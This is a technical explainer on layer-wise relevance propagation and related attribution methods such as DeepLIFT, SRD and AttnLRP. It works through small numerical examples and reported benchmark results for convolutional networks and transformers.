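| Sigmoid at −0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.25 | −49.75 | −0.02 |

Dividing by a_j would therefore roughly double the relevance at a tanh neuron with a pre-activation of 2, and multiply it by 6.3 at a GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −1. Ten layers of such tanh neurons would multiply the relevance by almost 1,500. The conservation check does detect this mistake.

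Standard practice treats the activation function as a separate step and passes relevance through it unchanged. Becking and colleagues call this an identity backward pass, and most LRP methods use it even for curved activation functions. The justification is that an activation function has only one input, so that input must receive all the relevance if the total is to stay the same, whatever the shape of the curve.

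Ancona and colleagues offer another way to understand this practice. The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient × input on a ReLU network relied on a_j / z_j equalling the ReLU's derivative. The rest of the proof holds for any activation function, so LRP-0 is gradient × input with each activation function's derivative replaced by a_j / z_j. In code, this means overriding only that derivative in the library's ordinary backward pass.

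Replacing the activation function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input can change the result a great deal. At a pre-activation of 2, tanh is nearly flat, so its derivative is only 0.071. The ratio is 0.482, almost seven times as large, because it measures the average slope from 0 to 2. Unlike the gradient, LRP therefore accounts for the fact that a saturated neuron can contribute strongly to the score even when small changes in its input no longer affect the score. For GELU at −1, even the signs differ. The derivative is negative because the curve is falling there, but the ratio is positive because the neuron's value and its pre-activation are both negative.

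The ratio can be read as an average slope from zero only if the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU, tanh and GELU are. A sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so when the pre-activation is close to zero, the ratio in LRP-0 is about 0.5 divided by a tiny number, which is very large in magnitude. Moving the pre-activation from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the ratio from about 50 to about −50, so the messages change sign although the neuron's value barely moves.

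Ancona and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, each with a different activation function, on handwritten digits. LRP-ε gave no meaningful maps for the networks with sigmoid or softplus, neither of which is zero at zero. The relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. They suspect that the exploding ratio caused this, but they didn't isolate its effect.

The remedy is to explain only the part of the value that the pre-activation accounts for. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, does this by comparing each neuron's value with its value for a reference input that the user chooses. It replaces a_j / z_j with the change in post-activation divided by the change in pre-activation. If the reference pre-activation is 0, this ratio for a sigmoid at 0.01 is (0.5025 − 0.5) / 0.01 = 0.25, and it is the same at −0.01. The constant 0.5 drops out, much as a bias does when it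 keeps its own share of the relevance.

### Whether inactive neurons receive relevance

LRP-0 assigns no relevance to an inactive neuron, and neither do the other rules that weight a connection by the lower neuron's value. The flat and squared-weight rules ignore this value, so they can assign relevance to inactive neurons. They are exceptions to Gu and colleagues' statement that only active neurons can receive relevance under any LRP rule.

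The main argument for giving h3 zero relevance is still that it added nothing to the score. Conservation supports this, since any relevance given to h3 would have to come from h1 and h2, which produced the score. Giving h3 relevance would also make the signs wrong, as it did with the flat rule, because LRP-0 would then credit x₁ for switching h3 off.

The opposing argument is that a neuron can matter even when its output is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which two inputs of −1 bring a ReLU's output to 0, whereas the reference input gives 2. The gradient for each input is zero, even though the inputs changed the output. DeepLIFT detects this change because the neuron's difference from its reference value isn't zero.

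With (0, 1) as the reference input, the small network's hidden neurons have the values 0, 2 and 1, and its output is 5. For the actual input (2, 1), they have the values 1, 4 and 0, and the output is 6. The difference of 1 consists of 2 through h1, 2 through h2 and −3 through h3. All of it goes to x₁, the only input that changed, and the −3 is the reduction in output from x₁ switching h3 off. The result depends on the reference, since with (0, 0), h3 is inactive for both inputs and gets nothing, as in LRP. DeepLIFT also explains the increase from 5 to 6 rather than the full output of 6.

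A simpler way to find out why a particular neuron is silent is to treat that neuron as the output and start from its pre-activation, which leaves LRP unchanged. For h3, starting from −3 gives −4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, which fully explains why it is silent. Starting from its post-activation would give a blank map.

Starting from a neuron's pre-activation also helps with features that matter by being absent. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that a map can show an inhibiting feature only if the feature is in the image. For the input (0, 1), the LRP-0 map of the small network is (0, 5), so x₁ gets no relevance, although raising it to 0.5 would switch h3 off and halve the output to 2.5. The paper suggests explaining the same score on inputs that do contain the feature. At (0.2, 1), the map is (−1, 5), and the negative relevance of x₁ shows the inhibition. With LRP, this works only while h3 is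 active. Once x₁ reaches 0.5, h3 is fully inhibited and drops out of the map, along with the negative evidence that passed through it. Starting from the pre-activation of h3 avoids this loss.

### A variant for mostly empty inputs

Zeros are especially common in models that predict how a drug molecule binds to a protein. The network in *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues, 2018) takes as input a cube 24 ångströms wide, divided into a fine grid, with a channel for each of 35 types of atom. Much of the cube contains no atoms of either molecule, only water that the model doesn't represent, so the values there are zero.

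They report that relevance is lost or becomes unbounded at what they call dead nodes, neurons with a pre-activation of zero. These neurons probably have a nonzero value because of the bias, since a ReLU neuron with a value of zero receives no relevance under LRP-0 and so has none to lose. Over empty space, all the contributions to a neuron in the first layer are zero, and a positive bias is then its entire value. The neuron receives relevance from above, but their formula has only the contributions in its denominator, so it divides by zero. More than 99% of the dead nodes they found were in the first layer, almost all of them over empty space, which fits this explanation.

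Their variant, conserved LRP, takes the relevance away from the dead nodes and divides it among the other neurons in the layer in proportion to their values. (They abbreviate it as CLRP, as Gu and colleagues do with contrastive LRP, which has nothing to do with it.) Suppose the hidden layer of the small network had a fourth neuron of this kind with a relevance of 3. The other neurons have relevances of 2, 4 and 0. The result depends on which values one uses:

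| Values that set the proportions | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-activations 1, 4, 0 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 0 | 9 |
| Pre-activations 1, 4, −3 | 3.5 | 10 | −4.5 | 9 |

The printed formula uses the word "preactivations". If that means the values before the ReLU, the formula gives relevance to the inactive h3 and inflates the relevance of the others to compensate. Reading it as the values after the ReLU is safer. The relevance again adds up to the same total either way, so the sum doesn't show which values were used.

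Even then, the variant restores the total by moving relevance to neurons that did not contribute to it. Relevance from a bias response in an empty corner of the cube is assigned to atoms that may be far away. Including the bias in the denominator and leaving its share of the relevance with it avoids the division by zero without moving relevance elsewhere.

Hochuli and colleagues in effect do this too, in a separate picture that maps the relevance of the first-layer dead nodes back onto the grid. For a drug that blocks an HIV enzyme, the empty space just outside the binding site had negative relevance. They infer that filling the space would improve the score and note that some HIV drugs do extend there. The map doesn't fully support this inference, because negative relevance means that the bias response at that position lowered the score, but whether an atom there would weaken or strengthen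 the response depends on the weights for that type of atom. Removing or adding atoms and running the network again would test this directly. Hochuli and colleagues found the atom maps from conserved LRP often harder to interpret than those from their other methods, and consider conserved LRP most useful for examining empty space.

*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) makes the most far-reaching case for counting inactive neurons. It argues that the pattern of active and inactive neurons carries much of a network's information. Its method defines relevance on the values before the ReLU and shares it between whole feature vectors instead of single neurons. The lower layer still sends its post-activations.

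## The experiment that found noisy and overly sparse maps

Han and colleagues compared three versions of their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD). They report that using single neurons gave very noisy maps and that using post-activation values gave maps that were too sparse.

### How SRD divides relevance

SRD assigns one relevance score to each feature vector, which holds the values of all channels at one location. In the upper convolutional layers of VGG-16, the 512 neurons at each location share one score. These neurons respond to the same patch of the image, and Han and colleagues argue that they encode a concept jointly, so the value of one channel means little by itself.

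Suppose location j in the upper layer has relevance R_j. SRD divides it among the lower locations i as follows:

1. Each lower location sends its post-activation vector through the weights. This gives a contribution vector z_ij, with one entry for each channel of j.
2. The contribution vectors add up to the pre-activation vector z_j. SRD includes the bias by dividing it among the lower locations in proportion to the lengths of their vectors.
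3. The share of location i is (z_ij · z_j) / (z_j · z_j). The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
4. Location i receives this share of R_j, and adds up what it receives from all upper locations.

The shares add up to 1 because the contribution vectors add up to z_j. In slides about the paper, Han and colleagues describe a share as a projection, or how far a contribution extends in the direction of the final vector.

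The hidden layer of the small network can be treated as one feature vector, (1, 4, −3), to which x₁ contributes (6, 2, −4) and x₂ contributes (−5, 2, 1). The inner product of the hidden vector with itself is 1 + 16 + 9 = 26. Its inner product with the contribution from x₁ is 6 + 8 + 12 = 26, and with the contribution from x₂ it is −5 + 8 − 3 = 0. Dividing by 26 gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0. If the vector has a relevance of 6, the map is (6, 0), compared with (14, −8) under LRP-0.

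SRD's share is also an average of the LRP-0 fractions z_ij / z_j, with each neuron weighted in proportion to its squared pre-activation. The weights here are 1/26 for h1, 16/26 for h2 and 9/26 for h3, so the fractions of 6 and −5 at h1 have little effect. The jump at h1's threshold also disappears, because h1's weight is zero there. As x₂ rises from 1.19 to 1.21, its share goes from 0.25 to 0.28.

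But this division doesn't use the weights from the hidden neurons to the output, which are 2, 1 and 3. Almost half of x₁'s share, 12/26, comes from pushing down h3, even though a higher h3 would have raised the score. If we set x₂ to zero, the score rises from 6 to 14, and if we set x₁ to zero, it falls only to 5. SRD still gives all the relevance to x₁ because it measures how the inputs produced the hidden vector, not which parts of that vector raised the score.

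SRD's shares also depend on the scale of each channel. If we multiply h1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network computes the same function and LRP-0 gives the same map. But the hidden vector becomes (10, 4, −3), and SRD's shares change from 1 and 0 to 4.96 and −3.96. The cancelling contributions at h1 now dominate the result.

### What the ablation compared

An ablation changes one part of a method at a time to see what each part does. The appendix of Han and colleagues describes three versions:

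| Unit | Values at the receiving end | Description of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Not specified, but equated with LRP-0 | "very noisy" |
| Feature vector | Post-activation | "too sparse" |
| Feature vector | Pre-activation | The finished method |

The evidence is a set of pictures for ResNet50 (an image network with shortcut connections) and VGG16, without scores. The noise appears in the version with single neurons, and the finished method also uses pre-activation values, so the experiment doesn't show that these values cause noise.

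The ablation doesn't test single neurons with each kind of value, so it can't separate the two factors. On a ReLU network, that test would probably have shown no difference, because with one channel SRD's share reduces to the LRP-0 fraction z_ij / z_j, and either value gives the same result. The choice of value matters only when active and inactive neurons share one relevance score.

The appendix gives no formula for the post-activation version, so this is a reconstruction. The natural candidate replaces z_j in the inner products with the post-activation vector, here (1, 4, 0). Its inner product with itself is 17. Its inner product with the contribution from x₁ is 6 + 8 = 14, and with the contribution from x₂ it is −5 + 8 = 3. The shares are therefore 14/17 and 3/17, or about 0.82 and 0.18.

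On the small network, the post-activation version is the less sparse of the two. Another possible formula applies the ReLU to the contribution vectors first, which would give x₁ and x₂ shares of 0.64 and 0.36 after rescaling, a less sparse result still. This example shows that post-activation values don't necessarily make a map sparser, though an example with two inputs can't establish what happens in a photograph.

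Locations where every channel is off get no relevance in either vector version, so they don't explain a difference between the two. Both versions send post-activations, so such a location sends a vector of zeros and contributes nothing. Its part of the bias is also zero, because SRD sets that part by the length of the vector. The location drops out of the map, together with everything that would have reached the pixels through it, which could make the map sparse. By the printed formulas, these locations get no relevance in the finished method either.

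Locations where almost every channel is off may explain more. Take h2 out of the hidden vector, so that only h1 is active:

| Receiving vector | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, (1, −3) | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Post-activation, (1, 0) | 6 | −5 |

With post-activation values, the vector shrinks to a single neuron, and the large cancelling shares of LRP-0 return. In a photograph, a few such locations could produce very strong pixels. Han and colleagues divide maps by their largest value before comparing them, which would make the other pixels look faint. If they prepared the ablation pictures the same way, a map with a few extreme pixels would look sparse. This is a guess, but a histogram of the relevance scores would be enough to check it.

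### What the on/off pattern shows

Han and colleagues base their case for pre-activation values on another experiment. They ran a network on a photograph and stored which ReLU neurons were on and which input each max-pooling block selected. They then ran the network on an array of zeros, using the stored pattern instead of making new ReLU and max-pooling decisions. VGG16 still assigned the correct class, out of 1,000, for 57.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 69.8% normally. For ResNet50, the figures were 56.9% and 74.4%.

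They repeated this with an input of ones and with random noise. In a further variant, they kept the ReLU as well as the pattern, so that a neuron that the pattern marks as on still couldn't output a negative number:

| Second input | VGG16, pattern only | VGG16, pattern and ReLU | ResNet50, pattern only | ResNet50, pattern and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 57.5% | 68.5% | 56.9% | 73.3% |
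| Ones | 52.7% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 29.0% | 68.5% | 30.4% | 73.7% |

When the second run keeps the ReLU on/off pattern from the image, accuracy is nearly normal whatever the second input is. The network still receives information about the image through this pattern, which is applied at every layer. The convolutional layers of VGG16 contain about 13.5 million ReLU neurons, so the pattern has about 13.5 million on/off values. The photograph itself, at 224 × 224 pixels with 8 bits per colour, takes up only 1.2 million bits.

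Once the pattern is fixed, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With a blank input, where every value is zero, only the constant remains, and it equals the amount that LRP-0 leaves with the biases. In the earlier example where h3 had a bias of 4, all three hidden neurons were on. With that pattern and inputs of zero, the network outputs 4 × 3 = 12, which is the bias share in the first row of that table. The blank-input result therefore means that VGG16's bias shares alone rank the right class first for 57.5% of images. This fits with the large bias share that Gibaru and Nyiri found on VGG-16.

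The pixels determine which neurons are on, but LRP-0 treats that pattern as fixed and doesn't identify which pixels produced it.

It doesn't follow that inactive neurons should receive relevance. We can identify them from a list of the active ones, and LRP-0 uses the complete pattern when it sets the relevance of inactive neurons to zero. SRD also doesn't measure what the pattern depends on. With a pre-activation of 1, h1 is the neuron closest to switching, yet it has the smallest weight in the shares. SRD's result for this input does match a simple test, because removing x₁ would switch h1 off and h3 on, while removing x₂ would leave the pattern unchanged. But raising x₂ from 1 to 1.2 would also change the pattern, and x₂'s share is zero.

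Other researchers have found that on/off patterns carry a lot of information. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) reports that a ReLU network stores almost everything it learns in its on/off decisions. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the post-activations of one layer at a time with zeros and a single positive constant, without retraining. By their estimate, the first and last convolutional layers of a small network for handwritten digits kept more than 90% of the information needed for classification, but accuracy fell when they changed the middle layers. In VGG16, the last layer also kept much of the information, while accuracy varied from layer to layer. Han and colleagues ran a similar test and did better than random guessing at every layer.

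Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, went further by damaging the pattern. They separated the sign of each neuron's value from its size, counting inactive ReLU neurons as negative. Flipping 20% of the signs cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. When they instead replaced every size with a random number and restored the original signs at each layer, a ResNet-18 still reached 93–95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a plain ReLU network without shortcuts lost about 36 percentage points on photographs of house numbers.

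This is better evidence that networks depend on the pattern because, as Göring and colleagues point out, a signal can be informative without being causal. But we learn little from it about inactive ReLU neurons. Their flip negates a neuron's output without changing its size, so an output of zero stays zero. In a ReLU network, the damage therefore comes from active neurons, which now send negative values that a ReLU never produces.

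### How SRD compares with the z+ rule

Han and colleagues compared SRD with 13 other methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs with outlines of the objects in them. They calculated SRD maps at several resolutions. The table shows the results for SRD at full pixel resolution and at a coarser 28 × 28, alongside those for the z+ rule and gradient × input.

| Network and method | Top pixel on the object | Positive relevance on the object | Sparseness | Fidelity | Change under noise |
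|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, gradient × input | 0.781 | 0.387 | 0.630 | −0.013 | 0.181 |
| VGG16, z+ | 0.855 | 0.456 | 0.535 | 0.098 | 0.182 |
| VGG16, SRD, full | 0.925 | 0.561 | 0.788 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| VGG16, SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.948 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.206 | 0.406 |
| ResNet50, gradient × input | 0.639 | 0.361 | 0.626 | −0.018 | 0.178 |
| ResNet50, z+ | 0.543 | 0.332 | 0.572 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
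| ResNet50, SRD, full | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.724 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| ResNet50, SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.952 | 0.579 | 0.628 | 0.142 | 0.375 |

Higher values are better in every column except the last. Fidelity is the correlation between the relevance of 200 randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the logit from setting those pixels to zero.

SRD located the objects better than z+ on both networks, by a wide margin on ResNet50. On VGG16, though, z+ had higher fidelity than SRD at full resolution. SRD's best fidelity scores come from the coarse maps, which change much more under noise, so no single version of SRD has all of these advantages.

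Sparseness is scored with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has equal relevance and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of it. A higher score counts as better, and the full-resolution version of SRD has the highest of any method on VGG16, 0.788. If the post-activation maps in the ablation are sparser than SRD's, they would score higher on this measure. To show that these maps are too sparse, Han and colleagues would need to report the maps' localization and fidelity, and the ablation includes neither.

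The score doesn't separate clean maps from noisy ones either. On VGG16, gradient × input, which is LRP-0 with the biases left out of the map, scores 0.630, while the much smoother z+ maps score 0.535. A speckled map can have a high Gini index if a few of its pixels are very strong.

The z+ rule alone represents LRP poorly, because many researchers had moved to composite strategies by 2019. Two papers from 2026 suggest how much this matters. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), a combination of the bounded-pixel rule, LRP-γ and LRP-ε placed 0.711 of the positive relevance on the object, compared with at most 0.637 for LRP-ε alone and 0.481 for the plain gradient. The plain gradient scored 0.394 on VGG16 in the SRD benchmark, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the rules is as large as many of the gaps between methods in the SRD paper.

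*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes a random map in its tests on VGG16. LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 scored 0.615 for positive relevance on the object, and the random map scored 0.425. A random map scores this high because its expected score is the fraction of the image that the object covers. The SRD benchmark has no random baseline, so a score like 0.456 for z+ is hard to judge.

Han and colleagues also tested whether someone could manipulate the maps. For 100 pairs of images, they searched for a barely visible change to one image that would make its map resemble the other's while leaving VGG16's output almost unchanged. SRD maps kept more of their original structure than those of the five other methods they attacked, including z+. They set the starting relevance at every location to 1 for this test, because the usual starting values come from another explanation method. The result therefore supports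 the way SRD passes relevance down through the convolutional layers, but the maps in this test didn't refer to any class.

### Other activation functions

Han and colleagues say that SRD works with various activation functions because it uses pre-activation values. They trained a ResNet50 with each of six functions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured fidelity:

| Activation function | SRD | Best other method | Name of that method |
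|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.078 | 0.064 | Guided backpropagation |
| ELU | 0.214 | 0.209 | FullGrad |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.065 | 0.031 | Score-CAM |
| Swish | 0.194 | 0.171 | FullGrad |
| GELU | 0.128 | 0.095 | FullGrad |
| Tanh | 0.115 | 0.107 | FullGrad |

SRD came first every time, although its lead for ELU and tanh is tiny and the table gives no margins of error. FullGrad, a gradient method that also accounts for the biases, came second for four of the six functions.

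The test doesn't show that pre-activation values are the reason, because the post-activation version of SRD wasn't run on the same six networks. The only LRP rule in the comparison is again z+, and it has a score only for ReLU (0.039). LRP-0 and LRP-ε can pass relevance unchanged through any of these activation functions, so either could have been a baseline for all six.

### What the last layer adds

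SRD computes a starting relevance for each location in the last convolutional layer using Grad-CAM, a gradient method. For each class, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over all locations in a channel and uses the average as that channel's weight. A location's score for the class is the weighted sum of the channels at that location. SRD then subtracts the average score over all classes (class-centring) and replaces negative results with zero (clamping).

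The map depends on the class only through this step, since the shares in the layers below are the same for every class. This step also breaks conservation. In the small network, the hidden vector scores 6 for A and 5 for B. Subtracting the average of 5.5 leaves a starting relevance of 0.5 for A, so its map is (0.5, 0). For B it leaves −0.5, which is set to zero, so the map is blank. A photograph's map is usually not blank, because some of its many locations favour the class, but it still doesn't add up to the logit.

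A follow-up by the same group measures how much these two operations contribute. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compared the plain Grad-CAM scores, the centred scores, and the centred and clamped scores at full resolution:

| Network and starting relevance | Top pixel on the object | Positive relevance on the object | Sparseness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
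| VGG16, plain | 0.906 | 0.490 | 0.746 | 0.068 |
| VGG16, centred | 0.920 | 0.404 | 0.748 | 0.071 |
| VGG16, centred and clamped | 0.925 | 0.561 | 0.788 | 0.069 |
| ResNet50, plain | 0.918 | 0.507 | 0.596 | 0.075 |
| ResNet50, centred | 0.958 | 0.439 | 0.629 | 0.078 |
| ResNet50, centred and clamped | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.724 | 0.082 |

Centring alone puts less of the positive relevance on the object, and clamping more than makes up for it. The fidelity scores hardly change.

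On VGG16, SRD places 0.561 of the positive relevance on the object and z+ places 0.456. With the plain starting scores, SRD's figure drops to 0.490, so about two thirds of its lead comes from centring and clamping the scores at the last layer, which has nothing to do with feature vectors or pre-activation values. One could start z+ from the same centred and clamped scores. On ResNet50, SRD keeps most of its lead without these two operations, with 0.507 compared with 0.332 for z+. Part of that lead may come from how the methods handle the shortcut connections, which Han and colleagues say many methods struggle with.

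The follow-up also offers a more careful argument for using vectors, but it doesn't repeat the ablation of pre- and post-activation values. Kim and colleagues note that LRP doesn't specify how to combine the relevance of a feature vector's neurons into one score. They give the example of two locations with relevances of (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). The second location scores higher if one adds the signed values (0.8 compared with 0), but the first scores higher if one adds the absolute values (2 compared with 0.8).

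The same thing happens with the LRP-0 messages in the small network. The three hidden neurons send (12, 2, 0) to x₁ and (−10, 2, 0) to x₂:

| Way of combining the messages | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 14 | −8 |
| Sum of absolute values | 14 | 12 |
| Sum of positive values | 14 | 2 |

The argument is correct within its limits, and Kim and colleagues say explicitly that it is not an objection to neuron-level relevance when the question is about neurons. But the signed sum is the only one of the three that always conserves relevance, which is a reason to choose it for anyone who wants the scores to add up to the output. SRD avoids choosing among these sums by weighting each neuron by its squared pre-activation.

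For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, Kim and colleagues use a version of LRP instead of SRD. To get one score per patch, they take the length of its relevance vector. In the small network this would give 12.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for x₂, and x₂ would lose its negative sign.

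## Applying LRP to transformers and other networks without ReLU

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image models, cause two problems for LRP. Their hidden values can be negative, and some of their layers multiply or divide one computed value by another.

On a ReLU network without biases, the relevance from gradient × input adds up exactly to the score, because doubling the input doubles the output. A product of two inputs doesn't scale this way. For 2 × 3 = 6, the derivatives are 3 and 2, so gradient × input gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. Normalization rescales a set of values to a fixed spread, so doubling all of them doesn't change the output, and the relevance adds up to almost zero.

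*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) traces the loss of conservation to attention and layer normalization and introduces new rules for both. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) adds rules for the softmax inside attention and for products. Most later work builds on one of these two sets of rules.

### Activation functions and negative values

Passing relevance through the activation function unchanged, R_i = R_j, also works for GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many transformers use. Each multiplies the pre-activation by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

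GELU(z) = z · Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

GELU computes zΦ(z) and SiLU computes zσ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the sigmoid. The LRP rule for these functions treats the gate, Φ(z) or σ(z), as a constant. The ratio of output to input equals the gate, so it stays finite at z = 0, where it is 0.5 for both functions.

The ordinary gradient of GELU also differentiates its gate, so it reverses the sign of a neuron's relevance at a pre-activation of −1. Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient everywhere except in attention and normalization. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations therefore had no LRP rule for the fully connected blocks, particularly their activation functions.

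Negative values cause more trouble for rules that favour positive contributions. A GELU neuron with only negative contributions still outputs a small negative value, so it can receive relevance, but the z+ rule has no positively contributing neurons to pass it to. The usual LRP-γ formula also fails, because it is meant for lower neurons that have no negative values.

Achtibat and colleagues use a more general form that strengthens the contributions with the same sign as the neuron's pre-activation:

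R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ z_j⁺) · R_j if z_j > 0

When z_j is negative, both plus signs in the superscripts become minus signs. In the small network, h3 has contributions of −4 and 1 and a pre-activation of −3. LRP-0 gives them fractions of 1.33 and −0.33, and this rule with γ = 1 gives them 1.14 and −0.14. Under both rules, the larger fraction goes to the input that made the neuron negative.

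### Residual sums

A residual connection adds a block's input a to its output b. LRP can treat the sum as a neuron with two contributions:

R_a = a / (a + b) · R and R_b = b / (a + b) · R

This is LRP-0, so the shares become large and opposite in sign when a and b nearly cancel. The table compares LRP-0 with the alternatives, and each pair gives the shares for a and b.

| Rule | a = 6, b = −5 | a = −3, b = −1 | a = 5, b = −6 |
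|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6, −5 | 0.75, 0.25 | −5, 6 |
| General LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.71, −0.71 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.71, 1.71 |
| Absolute sizes | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| z+ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| z+ with fallback to negative contributions | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

The z+ rule loses all the relevance in the middle column, and falling back to the negative contributions restores it. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+ rule loses part of the output while their node-wise rule conserves the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional image network with GELUs, layer normalization and residual connections.

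The fallback doesn't fix the last column. There, b makes the sum negative, but a still gets all the relevance. The general LRP-γ rule gives most of it to b.

Gibaru and Nyiri also measured faithfulness on this network by the area between two perturbation curves (ABPC). One curve shows how the network's score changes when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and the other when the least relevant are removed first. A large area means the map ranks the pixels well. The node-wise rule with Hebbian weights had the highest ABPC of all the rules tested. ABPC depends only on the order of the pixels, so a high value doesn't mean the signs in the map are right.

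Residual connections also make it harder to check that total relevance is the same in every layer, because some relevance bypasses the block. Xiong and colleagues handle this by copying the bypassing values into each layer they skip, which turns the network into a plain chain of layers.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a set of N values and divides by their spread:

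y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input multiplies the total relevance at layer normalization by 1 − variance / (variance + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

Their remedy is to hold the denominator constant, which makes the layer linear. LRP-0 then gives

R_i = Σ_j x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − mean) · R_j

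where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same treatment of the division from a Taylor expansion around zero.

The values 6 and 2 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so they are normalized to 1 and −1. If the normalized values have relevances of 3 and 1, the rule gives 6 to the first input and −2 to the second. The total is still 4, but subtracting the mean has given the inputs relevances of opposite signs. RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalization common in large language models, doesn't subtract the mean, so its inputs keep the relevances of 3 and 1.

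Holding the denominator constant also hides part of an input's effect. Raising the 6 to 8 would increase the standard deviation from 2 to 3 and leave the normalized values at 1 and −1, but the map doesn't show that the larger standard deviation cancels the change.

### Attention

Attention lets each token in a transformer collect information from other tokens. Each token has three computed vectors, a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query of one token by the keys of the others, and the results, divided by a constant, are the attention logits. A softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

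O_j = Σ_i A_ji V_i

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 4 and 8. The contributions are 3 and 2, so the output is 5. Let its relevance also be 5.

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant and treat them as the weights of a linear layer:

R(V_i) = Σ_j (A_ji V_i / O_j) R_j

The two values then get relevance scores of 3 and 2. This version, which later papers call CP-LRP, is simple and conserves relevance. But the queries and keys get no relevance, so the map can't show why the token attended to one word rather than another.

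AttnLRP gives the attention weights a share as well. For a product of N computed values, its rule gives each factor an equal part of the relevance, R / N. Achtibat and colleagues derive this from Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors, with zero as the baseline. Combined with the split of the sum, the rule for attention is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp) · R_jp

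where p runs over the entries of the value vector. The values receive the same terms, added up over j instead. In the example, the relevance of 5 splits into 1.5 and 1 for the values and 1.5 and 1 for the attention weights. The 2 in the denominator corrects the double counting that gradient × input produces at products.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. With u_i for the attention logits and R(A_i) for the relevance of the weights, AttnLRP uses

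R(u_i) = u_i (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_k R(A_k))

Logits of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights in the example. The first logit gets a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41. The negative sign makes sense because raising this logit would shift attention from the value of 8 to the value of 4 and lower the output. The second logit gets no relevance because its value is zero, even though raising it would raise the output.

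The weights had a relevance of 2.5, so 2.91 remains at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues count this as a bias, because a softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance only if we include the relevance that stays at the softmaxes, which is more than half of the total in this example.

The relevances also change when the same constant is added to every logit, even though this has no effect on the network. For example, adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances to −0.79 and 0.38, with the same sum as before.

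Forcing all the relevance through the softmax is worse because it can lead to division by zero. Earlier methods passed the relevance through unchanged or spread the bias share evenly. Both can give relevance to a logit of zero, which the next step down then divides by. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, where a model answers a question about Mount Everest, relevance reached about 10¹⁵ in size under both of these methods but stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

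After passing relevance back through the softmax, AttnLRP applies the product rule again to divide each logit's relevance between the query and the key. The rule also covers gated layers, which multiply the output of an activation function by another computed value.

These methods don't require many separate backward formulas in code. For CP-LRP, a programmer marks the attention weights and normalization denominators as constants and runs gradient × input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes AttnLRP for forecasting models in a similar way, using one backward pass with modified derivatives. It then averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many examples. LXT also offers a slower version that follows the mathematical rules explicitly.

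### What the repairs add

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately on classifiers of film reviews. In one test, they replaced every token with an "unknown" marker, then measured the probability of the correct class as they restored the tokens, most relevant first. A higher score is better in this test. In the other, they measured the squared change in the logits as they removed tokens, least relevant first, so a lower score is better.

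| Rules | SST-2, restoring | SST-2, removing | IMDB, restoring | IMDB, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Normalization denominators constant | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

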